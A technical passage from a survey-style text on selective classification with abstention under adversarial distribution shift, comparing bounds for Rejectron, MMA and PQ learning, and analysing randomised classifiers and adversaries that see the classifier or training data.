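If d = 2, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.2, and the adversary changes 10% of the test set, MMA's bound is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.0064, or about 0.026.

Theorem 5.3 of Goldwasser and colleagues limits Rejectron's error rate and its rejection rate on z to 0.076 each, so its rejection rate on x̃ is at most 0.176. At the same prices, Rejectron's bound is 0.076 + 0.2 × 0.176, or about 0.11. This comparison is slightly unfair to Rejectron, because the theorem's ε is chosen as if errors and rejections had the same price. When the price of an abstention is a fifth that of an error, ε = 0.034 is a better choice and lowers the bound to 0.088, which is still more than three times MMA's.

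The difference is largest when the adversary does nothing, where MMA's bound is 0.006 and Rejectron's is 0.092 at the original ε. Bringing the second term of MMA's bound down to 1% takes about 6,100 training examples, while limiting errors and rejections to 1% each under Theorem 5.3 takes about 830,000. These figures compare guarantees, and either algorithm may do much better on a particular test set.

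### Where the lower bound went

MMA does not contradict the √(d/n) lower bound, because that bound concerns a different sum. The earlier adversary hides one unseen positive among 20 honest negatives, so the learner must either reject 10% of the true test examples or have a 4.5% error rate. To do this, the adversary has to change at least 180 of the 200 positions, so αΔ is at least 0.18 when α = 0.2. The learner can answer "negative" throughout and have a loss of 0.045, far below MMA's bound. The adversary does the same damage as before, but MMA's bound grows with the number of changes the adversary needs.

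For the same reason, MMA does not bound errors and false rejections separately. In another example from the previous section, the adversary submitted 4,000 copies of 5.5 and put 800 examples in each of five other gaps. Rejectron rejected all 8,000 and made no errors. MMA abstains on about 3,200 of the copies and gets the other 800 or so wrong. It stops there because going further would require abstaining in all six gaps at once, and those abstentions would count as 1.2 errors for every error saved. Its loss is about 0.14, less than Rejectron's 0.16, but its error rate is 8%, above the 7.6% that Rejectron guarantees. Someone who can't tolerate 8% errors has to set α lower or use Rejectron.

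Theorem 3 implies that the error rate can't exceed the loss and the abstention rate can't exceed the loss divided by α. With 10% of the examples changed, the error rate is at most 2.6% and the abstention rate at most 13.2%. The theorem does not limit how many of those abstentions fall on honest examples.

In an appendix, Kalai and Kanade derive a PQ guarantee from their own. The learner builds a test set in which a fraction λ ≈ √(d/n) of the examples come from Q and the rest from P, and it sets α to about λ. Errors on Q and rejections on P then both enter the loss with weight about λ, so their sum is at most the loss divided by λ. MMA keeps the expected loss at about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, which makes the sum about √(d/n). In the other direction, a PQ guarantee gives only a loss of α times the total variation distance plus √(d/n). Kalai and Kanade therefore regard the fixed-price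 model as stronger.

When the test examples come from a distribution Q, the total variation distance |P − Q| replaces Δ, and their Theorem 1 bounds the expected loss by α|P − Q| + (2d log₂ 3n)/n. This bound can be too pessimistic. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q on [0, 1/2], the distance is 1/2, but any classifier's error rate under Q is at most twice its error rate under P. Their Theorem 2 accounts for this and lowers the bound in the running example from 0.106 to 0.012.

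Theorem 1 holds only on average and can't hold with high probability. Suppose P always produces the point 1, and Q produces 1 or 2 with equal probability. The training data contain no information about the label of 2, so a learner can't guarantee a loss below α on each 2 in the test set. The number of 2s varies by about √n around its mean, so with constant probability the loss exceeds α|P − Q| by at least α/√n. Theorem 3 does not have this problem because Δ counts the changes that actually occurred.

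### Linear regression

MMA also works when the labels are numbers, and for linear regression it needs no ERM oracle. Kalai and Kanade assume noisy labels between −1 and 1 whose average at each point x is a linear function w·x, where w and x have length at most 1. The loss uses the squared difference between the learner's prediction and that average. Because the true function may not fit the noisy training labels exactly, V contains every linear function whose predictions on the training data are close to those of h. FLIP does not apply because a numerical label has no opposite, so the learner finds the worst function in V by maximising a quadratic function over the intersection of two ellipsoids. This problem is non-convex, but polynomial-time algorithms exist for it because it is a case of the Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem. The expected loss is at most α|P − Q| plus a term of order (log n)/√n.

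### Later guarantees and what their adversaries know

Much of the recent work is on removing the ERM oracle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that this is probably impossible without further assumptions. They study learners that may reject a test set only as a whole, and prove that this seemingly easier task is computationally equivalent to PQ learning when P can be any distribution. For halfspaces, both tasks are at least as hard as learning DNFs (ORs of ANDs), for which no efficient algorithm is known after decades of work. Since MMA's guarantee yields a PQ learner, an efficient algorithm with that guarantee for halfspaces would also give an efficient algorithm for learning DNFs.

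Klivans and colleagues avoid it for halfspaces by letting the learner choose points and ask for their labels. The learner uses these labels to estimate the boundary, and accepts only points far enough away that the estimation error cannot change their label. It then transforms the remaining training data so that a good share of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats the process until almost none are left. It fixes h and S before it sees any test example. The theorem is about test examples drawn from an arbitrary Q, but the argument applies to every point the learner accepts, so an adversary that had read both h and S should still find no error to repeat.

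*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that P is a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its algorithm rejects regions, defined by polynomials, where test examples heavily outnumber training examples with the same predicted label. It also tolerates wrong labels. If the best rule errs on 0.1% of both distributions, the bound allows about 4% errors at a rejection rate of 5%, compared with about 9% errors at a rejection rate of 18% for Rejectron. However, the guarantee is for PQ learning, so the adversary must choose Q before the training data is drawn.

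Kalai and Kanade left open what happens when examples arrive one at a time. In the sequential game of Blanchard and colleagues, abstentions on inserted examples don't count, while those on honest examples count in full. If the learner does not know P, the smallest achievable total of errors and abstentions on honest examples over T rounds is of order √(dT). This is √(d/T) per round, so the slow rate returns when only abstentions on honest examples count. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) had already proved that a total of order √T is unavoidable even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

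The √(dT) guarantee holds against an oblivious adversary, which fixes its insertions in advance. If the learner knows P, Blanchard and colleagues do much better, even against an adaptive adversary that sees all the learner's earlier answers. Their learner measures its remaining uncertainty by how likely the surviving rules are to shatter fresh draws from P. It abstains when both labels would leave more than three quarters of that uncertainty, so every mistake removes at least a quarter. With d = 2 and T = 10,000, it makes at most 64 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two honest examples.

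The hardest case combines an adaptive adversary with an unknown P. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives guarantees in this case only for classes that also have a finite "reduction dimension". Blanchard and colleagues improve the rates but still require this condition, which linear classifiers satisfy.

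## Deterministic learners and hidden random choices

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that because Rejectron makes no random choices, an adversary that knows its code can predict the S that any x̃ would produce. The adversary can run the algorithm on many candidate test sets and submit the one that does the most damage. If a learner makes random choices after receiving x̃, the adversary can't be certain that its trial runs will match the actual result.

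Deterministic learners are still easy to analyse. Once x, the labels and h are fixed, such a learner is a function that maps each test set to a set S, so a guarantee for every x̃ covers every strategy the adversary could use. This includes randomized strategies, because choosing at random among several test sets does no more damage on average than always submitting the worst of them.

### Hidden coins and exposed coins

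For a randomized learner, r denotes the outcomes of the coins it uses after training h. A result is good if the errors and the false rejections both stay within their limits. One could ask for two guarantees.

- **Hidden coins:** for every x̃, with probability at least 1 − δ over r, the result is good.
- **Exposed coins:** with probability at least 1 − δ over r, the result is good for every x̃.

The hidden-coin guarantee protects against an adversary that must submit x̃ without knowing r, while the exposed-coin guarantee also protects against one that reads r first. If the learner is deterministic, the two guarantees are the same.

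An adversary that knows the learner's random choices in advance can cause a much higher error rate than one that doesn't. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the target be the empty interval, so that every correct label is negative. The learner has two classifiers that fit the training data, [2, 2] and [3, 3], which are wrong only at the points 2 and 3 respectively. It never abstains, and when the test set x̃ arrives, it tosses a fair coin to decide which classifier to use. Each test example is wrong under at most one of the classifiers, so an adversary that must choose the examples without knowing the outcome of the toss gets an expected error rate of at most 1/2. An adversary that knows the outcome in advance can submit n copies of the point where the chosen classifier is wrong and get an error rate of 1.

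The error rate of 1/2 is only an average. If the adversary submits 10,000 copies of 2, the learner gets either all of them wrong or all of them right. If the learner instead tosses a separate coin for each example, the expected error rate is still 1/2, but the actual rate falls between 48% and 52% with more than 99.9% probability.

Hiding the learner's coins can help more when it chooses among more classifiers. Suppose it draws uniformly at random from 1,000 classifiers, each wrong at a different single point. At most 100 points can each make up 1% or more of x̃, so if the coins are hidden, the error rate stays below 1% with probability at least 90%, whatever the adversary submits. If the coins are exposed, the adversary can fill x̃ with copies of the point where the drawn classifier is wrong, making the error rate 100%.

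A learner that can abstain doesn't need random choices in the two-classifier example. It can reject the points 2 and 3, where the classifiers disagree, and make no errors. Since P never produces either point, the learner doesn't reject any examples drawn from P.

### What it costs to expose the coins

If the set X of possible examples is finite, a union bound turns a hidden-coin guarantee into an exposed-coin one. Suppose that for each of the |X|ⁿ possible test sets, the learner's coins make it fail with probability at most β. Then the probability that the coins make it fail on at least one test set is at most |X|ⁿβ. A learner whose failure probability per test set is at most δ/|X|ⁿ therefore has the exposed-coin guarantee with failure probability at most δ.

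That number is very small, because with 80,000 possible examples and n = 10,000 there are about 2^163,000 test sets. Rejectron's bounds contain a term (1/n) log₂(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability of the random draws. If a randomised learner's bound had the same term for its random choices, replacing δ with δ/|X|ⁿ would add log₂|X|, or about 16, to the bound. The bound would then be useless, since the rate it limits can never exceed 1. On the real line |X| is infinite, so the union bound gives no finite limit.

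The overhead is much lower when the learner handles each test example separately. If a randomised classifier labels every point correctly with probability at least 3/4, the learner can run it k times with independent coins and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong at a given point with probability at most e^(−k/8), so it is wrong somewhere in X with probability at most |X|e^(−k/8). This union bound over points is enough because a classifier that is right at every point is right on every test set. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels, |X| is 2^6,272, and about 35,000 runs bring the failure probability down to 1%. The learner can toss all these coins in advance, publish them, and behave deterministically from then on.

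Far fewer runs are often enough. With the 1,000 classifiers above, a majority vote of three draws is wrong on some input only if the learner draws the same classifier more than once, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a related result for classifiers that add random noise to their input, against an adversary limited to a set of permitted perturbations. It converts such a classifier into a deterministic one while keeping its performance. It does the same for randomised procedures that certify a distance around an input within which the label can't change.

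For learners that choose S from the whole batch, it is better to count only the outcomes that differ on the data, as the proof for Rejectron does. With d = 2, n = 10,000 and 13 rounds, the proof has to cover about 2^400 regions instead of 2^163,000 test sets.

### Whether Rejectron needs to be deterministic

Goldwasser and colleagues assume an ERM that always returns the same rule for the same data. An ERM could instead break ties at random, both when it trains h and when it looks for rival rules.

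Neither bound changes. The proof of the error bound works for any h with no training errors and any choice among the top-scoring rivals. Lemma A.1, which bounds the rejections, covers every h and every sequence of rivals from C.

A stronger guarantee therefore holds. With probability at least 1 − δ over x and z, both bounds hold for every x̃ and every way of breaking the ties. They would hold even if an adversary saw the coins in advance or broke the ties itself. Their proof for PQ learning does use the deterministic ERM, to fix h before nature draws the test examples. That proof would also work with random tie-breaking, provided the learner trains h before it looks at the test set.

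Hidden random choices can still improve on the worst case. In the interval example, the adversary did best by submitting 762 copies of 5.5, one fewer than the 763 that would have triggered another round. Suppose the learner instead draws this threshold at random between 380 and 1,140 after x̃ arrives. Then m copies escape rejection with probability about (1,140 − m)/760, so the adversary does best with m = 570, which causes about 428 errors on average. If it knew the threshold, it would submit just under that number and cause about 760 errors on average. Randomising the threshold also raises the main term in the bound on rejections by about a tenth on average, because low thresholds allow more rounds.

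MMA, the fixed-price learner of Kalai and Kanade, abstains at random, so it depends on the adversary not knowing its random choices. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each position in advance and answers where the number is at least the abstention probability aᵢ. In the interval example with α = 0.2, it answers about 11 copies of 5.5 on average, however many the adversary submits. An adversary that knows the random numbers can put 331 copies in the positions with the highest numbers. If MMA gives all the copies the same abstention probability, it answers practically all of them, and its loss is at least 0.033, which is above the theorem's limit of 0.013 for a test set with 331 changes.

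### Adversaries that watch a randomised algorithm

The same distinction arose earlier in the study of online algorithms, which must serve each request in a sequence before they see the next. *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compares adversaries that know the algorithm's code but differ in how much they see of its random choices. Here too, an oblivious adversary fixes the whole request sequence in advance, while an adaptive one sees how the algorithm served the earlier requests.

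Researchers judge an online algorithm by the ratio of its cost to the adversary's cost of serving the same requests. The strongest adversary usually considered is adaptive and calculates its own cost once all the requests are known. Randomisation does not help against this adversary, because if a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio, a deterministic algorithm achieves it too.

The reason is easiest to see in a finite game. When both sides see every move in such a game, one of them can force a win. If no deterministic algorithm achieved the ratio, the adversary would have a plan that wins against every series of replies. That plan would also beat a randomised algorithm, whatever random choices it made. This argument proves that a good deterministic algorithm exists but doesn't provide a way to find one. Ben-David and colleagues show that it can be computed in very general cases.

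The argument does not carry over directly to learning, because the learner doesn't see the target f. In the introduction's example, two targets that fitted the training data disagreed about the point 3, and tossing a coin for each copy of 3 lowered the worst expected error rate from 100% to 50%. The coins help because f is fixed before the learner tosses them. If the adversary could choose between the two targets after seeing the answers, it could always make at least half of them wrong, and if the learner used one toss for the whole batch, it could make all of them wrong.

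Against an adaptive adversary, the hidden-coin guarantee covers each new batch only if the learner tosses new coins for it. If the learner reuses a random seed, the adversary may be able to infer the coins from earlier answers.

### The dispute over randomised classifiers

Researchers disagree about whether hidden random choices make a classifier more robust to the small, label-preserving perturbations allowed in most work on adversarial examples. In this setting, the classifier must label every input, and the adversary knows the classifier, including the probabilities of its random choices, but not their outcomes.

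Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue for randomisation. They model the problem as a game with two labels in which the adversary gains 1 for each error and incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each example it moves. They also consider a penalty that grows with the distance moved. The penalty might represent limited computing power or the risk of detection. Without it, the adversary has no reason to avoid pointless moves, and the game can have an uninteresting equilibrium in which the adversary pushes every example towards the decision boundary.

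With the penalty, no deterministic classifier is in equilibrium with its own best attack. The adversary moves only examples close enough to the boundary to cross it. After the attack, the strip on the positive side of the boundary contains the negative examples that crossed over, and the positive examples that were there have moved to the other side. The best classifier for the attacked data would label this strip negative and the strip on the other side positive. But once the classifier changes, the best attack changes too.

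Pinot and colleagues then mix the original classifier h₁ with this reply, h₂. For each example, the learner uses h₁ with probability w and h₂ otherwise. They show in their second theorem that if w is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture does strictly better than h₁ when each faces its own best attack.

When λ = 0.2 and w = 0.9, moving a vulnerable example across the boundary gains the adversary 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 against h₁ alone. Against the mixture, the same move fools only h₁, so it gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the adversary leaves the example where it is, h₂ still misclassifies it, but the learner uses h₂ only a tenth of the time, so the adversary gains 0.1. The mixture also exposes examples further from the boundary to attacks on h₂, but such an attack would gain 0.1 and incur a penalty of 0.2, so the adversary won't make it.

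They also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. The first network, trained to resist attacks, had a weight of 0.8, and the second, trained on attacks against the first, had a weight of 0.2. Under one strong attack, the mixture labelled 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. On unaltered images, the mixture labelled 80% correctly and the single network 83%.

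Experiments like this depend on the quality of the attack. An attacker that follows the gradient of a randomised network gets a different gradient with each set of coin tosses and may fail for that reason alone. The attack should instead target the average over the coin tosses, which Pinot and colleagues computed exactly. Even so, Dbouk and Shanbhag called for better ways of training such mixtures in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). Their *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the existing methods had turned out more vulnerable than their inventors first claimed, which cast "major doubts on their efficacy". The figures from 2020 are therefore weak evidence for randomisation, though the theorem doesn't depend on them.

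Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly how much a mixture gains. Their adversary pays no penalty. Call the error rate under the best attack the risk. For any mixture,

risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average matching penny gap.

The gap is named after the game of matching pennies, in which a player wins only by guessing the other's choice. For a given example, the gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the adversary could fool if it attacked each one separately, minus the largest total probability of the classifiers it can fool with a single perturbation. In the example with [2, 2] and [3, 3], the adversary can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

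The average risk in this formula is the risk against an adversary that sees which classifier the learner has drawn. The gap is therefore what the learner gains by keeping the draw secret. It can be anything from 0 to 1. If the classifiers have parallel boundaries, one perturbation fools all the vulnerable ones, so the gap is 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example where the gap is 1. They put a single example at the origin and choose a straight boundary at random from all those that lie just within the adversary's reach. The adversary can fool any one of these classifiers, but each requires a move in a different direction, so the risk is 1 if the adversary sees the draw and 0 if it does not.

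### When a deterministic classifier does as well

A mixture can perform better than each of its classifiers and still perform worse than a deterministic classifier built from them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two labels, there is always a deterministic classifier that performs at least as well as the mixture. It labels a point positive when the mixture's probability of doing so exceeds a chosen threshold t.

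The mixture of [2, 2] and [3, 3] outputs "positive" with probability 1/2 at the points 2 and 3, and never elsewhere. If the threshold t is below 1/2, the threshold classifier is positive at both points, and an adversary that can reach them forces an error rate of 1. If t is 1/2 or more, the classifier is negative everywhere and makes no errors. Averaged over all t between 0 and 1, the risk is 1/2, the same as the mixture's. In general, the average risk over the thresholds is at most the mixture's risk, so at least one threshold gives a classifier whose risk is no higher than the mixture's.

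For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, it is a version of randomised smoothing, which returns the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. In both cases the learner uses the same probabilities it would have used to pick an answer at random, but always gives the same answer to the same input.

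The theorem does not specify which threshold to use. If the target were [2, 3] instead of the empty interval, the low thresholds would give the correct labels at 2 and 3. Training data between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish these cases. The threshold classifier may also lie outside the learner's original class. Here, a low threshold gives a rule that is positive at 2 and 3 but not between them, so it is not an interval. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing finitely many rules from a class never beats the best single rule in it if the class also contains the unions and intersections of its rules' positive regions. This condition holds for rules that label everything to the right of a cut-off positive, but not for intervals.

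These results are compatible with those of Pinot and colleagues. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute much of the apparent conflict in this literature to the choice of class, since several theorems in favour of deterministic classifiers allow practically any classifier, while in practice a learner chooses from a limited family. The penalty also matters, because a mixture can make an attack succeed too rarely to justify the penalty, as with the attacks on h₂ above, while an attack on a deterministic classifier either always works or never does.

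With three or more labels, randomisation can be necessary even without a penalty. Take three equally likely examples with the labels A, B and C. Suppose the adversary can move any two of them to a common point, but cannot bring all three together. At each of the three meeting points, a deterministic classifier can be correct for only one of the two examples. An example is safe only if the classifier assigns its label at both of the points it can reach, so at most one of the three is safe and the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two labels at each meeting point has a risk of 1/2. With only two labels, two of the three examples would share a label, and a deterministic classifier could label both correctly at their meeting point. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*,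 note that most of the theory covers only two labels, and use graph theory to study the case with more.

All of these risks are averages over the coins, so we can learn little from them about an attacker that can try again. If each attempt at a given input succeeds with probability 1/2, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 99.9%. Lucas, Jagielski and others studied such attackers in 2023. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues distinguish their work from that setting because they are interested in long-run average error. A spammer who needs to get just one image past a filter may benefit from the filter's coins, since a deterministic filter would give the same answer for the same image every time.

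### When the adversary has seen S

The conference reviewer objected that a white-box adversary should also see S. This objection fails within a single round of the game because S does not exist until x̃ is fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues replied, and the reviewer wrote that the reply had addressed most of the main points, but kept the same score because the paper still lacked an experiment with the full algorithm.

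The objection does apply to a learner that publishes S and reuses it. Suppose the first batch in the interval example contains 4,000 copies of 5.5, and the ERM returns the shortest interval that covers them. Rejectron then removes only the point 5.5 from S. The adversary reads S and fills the next batch with 10,000 copies of 5.6. These all lie in S and h labels them negative, so the error rate is 100%. Hiding the learner's random choices would not have helped, because the adversary needs only the published S. If the learner runs Rejectron again on the new batch, it rejects all 10,000 copies in the first round.

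A learner can make the same mistake without publishing anything. To classify a single new example, Kalai and Kanade replace one example in the old test set with it and run MMA again. Their guarantee covers new examples drawn from the same Q as the old ones. But if the rest of the old test set is honest and an adversary submits 10,000 copies of 5.5 one at a time, each run contains only one copy. One example in a gap is too few for MMA to abstain, so it gets every copy wrong. If all the copies had arrived in one batch, it would have answered about 11 of them.

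Running Rejectron again on every batch barely weakens the guarantee. Each day has its own true test examples z, drawn from P, and the theorem concerns only the training data and that day's z. It therefore holds for any x̃, including one that the adversary designs after studying every earlier S. To keep the total failure probability over a year at 1%, the learner divides δ by 365. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, this raises ε* from 7.6% to 7.7%. The learner can use the same 10,000 training examples throughout the year.

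## An adversary that chooses the test distribution after seeing the classifier

A platform that runs Rejectron again on every batch has a guarantee for each batch. If it has to judge images as they arrive, it may prefer to run the algorithm at night and use the resulting S all the next day. This can work only if the next day's images come from the same source as the batch, which in PQ learning is the distribution Q. An attacker with a copy of the classifier h would choose Q based on h, and Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for PQ learning does not cover this case. They do not extend the theorem to it, but two inequalities from their proof are enough to do so, with the same error rates.

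### What PQ learning guarantees

Write err_Q for the probability that a fresh draw from Q lies in S and gets the wrong label, and rej_P for the probability that a fresh draw from P lies outside S. PQ learning requires their sum to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over independent draws of x from P and x̃ from Q. Theorem 5.2 of Goldwasser and colleagues gives such a guarantee for Rejectron. If its tolerance is

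ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q is at most 2ε* and rej_P is at most ε*.

For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 0.13. The learner may therefore misclassify up to 26% of future test examples and reject up to 13% of honest ones. For a single batch, both limits are 7.6%. Limiting future errors to 1% takes about 11 million training examples and as many test examples.

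The interval example does not reach the 26%. Suppose h is negative everywhere, the target is [5, 6], and Q draws from P except that it returns 5.5 with probability 12.5%. A test set then contains about 1,250 copies of 5.5. Rejectron rejects them only if there are at least 1,318, so it usually accepts them all. Its error rate under Q is then 12.5%. If Q returned 5.5 with probability well above 13%, Rejectron would usually reject the point.

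No learner can improve on the rate √(d/n) in general. The lower bound for PQ learning, Theorem 5.4, uses the earlier construction in which the positives are hidden among 400 numbers. Q is uniform over those numbers regardless of the target and the training data, so an adversary can force this rate without knowing either. The upper and lower bounds have very different constants, though. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the proof shows only that errors and rejections sum to at least 0.125% on average, while the upper bound from Theorem 5.2 is 40%.

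A learner that knew both P and Q could reject every point more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. These points would have total probability below ε under P. Each remaining error would be at most 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P, so err_Q would be at most h's error rate under P divided by ε. If h errs on 0.36% of P, then ε = 0.06 limits rejections under P and errors under Q to 6% each. Since ordinary learning gives an error rate of about d/n under P, the best choice of ε is about √(d/n).

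This calculation holds for any Q, including one chosen after seeing h. But the learner usually can't estimate P and Q well enough to apply the rule. If both are uniform over the same trillion points, samples of 10,000 from each will almost never share a point, so they look just as they would if P and Q did not overlap. Rejectron achieves a similar rate without estimating either distribution.

### Why the order of choices matters

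*Learning When to Stop* says PQ learning makes no assumptions about the relationship between P and Q. However, Q cannot depend on the training sample x, because the definition fixes Q before x is drawn.

A learner can satisfy this definition and still fail completely if Q depends on x. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the target be the empty interval. Suppose the learner runs Rejectron, except that it always answers "positive" in the middle half of the gap just to the right of the first training example, x₁. As in the introduction, any given point falls in this stretch with probability at most 1/n. If Q is fixed in advance, the stretch therefore has an average probability of at most 0.01% under Q, and by Markov's inequality that probability exceeds 1% in at most one case in a hundred. The override adds one percentage point to the error bound and one to the failure probability. But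 an adversary that sees x can choose a Q that puts all its probability on the stretch, which makes the error rate 100%.

In this attack, the adversary replaces the single distribution Q with a rule that assigns a distribution Qₓ to every training sample x. First x is drawn from P, and then the test sample x̃ is drawn from Qₓ. The two samples are now dependent, and so are the test examples if we average over x. All 10,000 test examples are the same number, which could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

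The stronger guarantee is also awkward to write down. The theorem for rewritten test sets has the form "with high probability, for every x̃", which makes sense because the probability is over x and z alone. The same form doesn't work with "for every Q", because the probability is partly over draws from Q, which can't be made until Q is fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the analysis may be extended to an adversary that knows h, but they call the probabilities "cumbersome even to denote" and don't give the extension.

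### Extending the guarantee

The statement needs two probabilities, with the choice of Q between them:

With probability at least 1 − δ/2 over x, for every distribution Q, with probability at least 1 − δ/2 over x̃ drawn from Q, err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*.

Because "for every Q" comes after the draw of x, Q may depend on x in any way, and therefore on h. Goldwasser and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from the two parts of their Theorem A.5.

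The first part, the paper's equation 14, is that for each fixed x and Q, err_Q is at most 2ε* with probability at least 1 − δ/2 over the draw of x̃. No training samples are excluded, so the bound also holds for the pair (x, Qₓ), whatever x is.

Its proof shows why the dependence does no harm. Both h, which x and f determine, and Q are fixed before nature draws x̃. Rejectron's error region consists of the points in S where h and f disagree, and it depends on x̃ only through the rival rules that the algorithm picks. With ε* = 0.132 there are at most seven rivals, so by Sauer's lemma the possible error regions contain at most 20,000¹⁴, or about 10⁶⁰, different subsets of any 20,000 points. By a standard bound, the chance that some region contains at most a fraction ε* of x̃ but has probability above 2ε* under Q is at most about 10⁶⁰ times 8e^(−165), which is below one in ten billion. Since Rejectron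 always stops with at most a fraction ε* of x̃ in its error region, err_Q almost never exceeds 2ε*.

The second part, equation 15, bounds rejections and does not involve Q. With probability at least 1 − δ/2 over x, rej_P is at most ε* for every x̃. As before, the proof counts all the regions that Rejectron could reject without rejecting a training example, so the bound covers any x̃ that a draw from Qₓ could produce. With seven rounds, the underlying lemma in fact limits rejections to 4.7%.

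Averaging over x gives a single probability. The rejection bound fails for at most a fraction δ/2 of training samples, and for each of the others the error bound fails with probability at most δ/2. The total failure probability is therefore at most δ, as in Theorem 5.2. The adversary may also choose Q at random, since the argument applies to each outcome of its random choices.

The argument relies on specific properties of Rejectron, which the learner with the override lacks. With more data, an arbitrary PQ learner can keep a second training sample secret, wait until the adversary has fixed Q, and then train a new classifier on the secret sample. Q may depend on the old sample but not on the new one, so the original definition applies. In the example above, the faulty stretch moves to a place the adversary could not have predicted. However, the learner needs another fresh sample each time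 it reveals a classifier and the adversary responds with a new Q.

### What the adversary gains by seeing the training data

Seeing x can help the adversary even though the bounds stay the same. In the interval example, suppose the adversary wants Rejectron to reject as much of P as possible, and the ERM returns rivals that each fill nearly a whole gap. Every rejected gap must contain more than 13% of the test examples, so the adversary can get at most seven gaps rejected.

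An adversary that hasn't seen x can choose seven well-separated points between 0 and 1 and let Q be uniform over them. Rejectron then rejects the gap around each point. Each of these gaps has an average length of about 2/n, so Rejectron rejects about 0.14% of P. An adversary that has seen x can put the seven points in the seven longest gaps, which together make up about 0.57% of P. Knowing the training data makes the attack four times as effective, but the share of P rejected is still far below the 4.7% limit.

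### What the adversary must not know

The extended guarantee still requires the adversary to choose Q before nature draws x̃ from it. The adversary may know in advance which S each possible test set would produce, but not which test set nature will draw. If it chooses Q after seeing x̃ or S, the previous section's attack on a reused S succeeds, because x̃ is not a sample from the new Q and so contains no information about it.

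If the platform only has to label the examples it already has, it doesn't need Q, because the error bound for rewritten test sets covers those examples with certainty. The factor of two in 2ε* comes from extending the proof from the observed batch to future examples. A platform that reuses S can use held-out examples from P to estimate how often it rejects honest images, but not to detect whether an attacker has switched to a different Q.

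### From a distribution to a number of changed examples

When the adversary rewrites a test set, we measure its interference by Δ, the fraction of positions it changed. In the version of the game where it chooses a distribution, we use the total variation distance between P and Q instead. A coupling, a joint way of drawing from both distributions, links the two measures.

We draw z from P and keep it with probability min(1, Q(z)/P(z)). Otherwise we replace it with a point z' that is more likely under Q than under P, chosen with probability proportional to Q(z') − P(z'). The result has distribution Q, and the probability of a replacement equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the minimum over all couplings.

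If a sample from Q is 5.5 with probability 12.5% and otherwise a draw from P, the total variation distance is 0.125. Applying the coupling to each of 10,000 true test examples changes about 1,250 of them, with a standard deviation of 33. Δ therefore varies around the total variation distance and is close to it when n is large.

The coupling also shows that an adversary that chooses Qₓ is a special case of one that rewrites test sets. The rewriting adversary knows x and h, so it can work out Qₓ and apply the coupling to z. The theorem for rewritten test sets therefore applies to every batch drawn from Qₓ, with the smaller limit of 7.6% if Rejectron uses that theorem's tolerance. The rewriting adversary also has more control over the test set. For example, it can submit exactly 762 copies of 5.5, while the number of copies in a batch drawn from a distribution would vary.

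The same coupling proves the introduction's bound, that the rejection rate under Q is at most rej_P plus the total variation distance. This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether mushrooms are edible. Its training images cover 100 species equally, and its test images cover nine of those species and one new one, also equally. The total variation distance is 0.91, but a classifier that accepts all 100 familiar species rejects at most the new one, which makes up 10% of the test images.

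A second bound is tighter in such cases. Points that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P add at most Λ·rej_P to the rejection rate under Q. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1/2, Λ is 2, so a rejection rate of 13% under P becomes at most 26% under Q. The total variation bound would allow 63%. Both bounds hold for every fixed S, P and Q, so they remain valid when Q depends on h.

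A platform may also receive images from several sources, each with its own attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues handle k such distributions by mixing their unlabelled examples in equal shares with fresh examples from P and running the learner once on the mixture. If the error rate on the mixture plus the rejection rate on P is below ε/(k + 1), then the error rates on all k sources and on P, plus the rejection rate on P, sum to at most ε. The extended guarantee for Rejectron also applies, because a mixture of distributions that depend on x is itself a distribution that depends on x.

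### Examples from a continuous range

If examples can be any real numbers, averaging the failure probability over x requires a technical condition. Standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to "measurable" sets, which include every set likely to arise in practice but not every conceivable one. The rule x ↦ Qₓ must therefore be measurable, meaning that for every measurable set A, Qₓ(A) is a measurable function of x. If an adversary used an extremely irregular rule that violated this condition, the probability that the learner fails might not exist.

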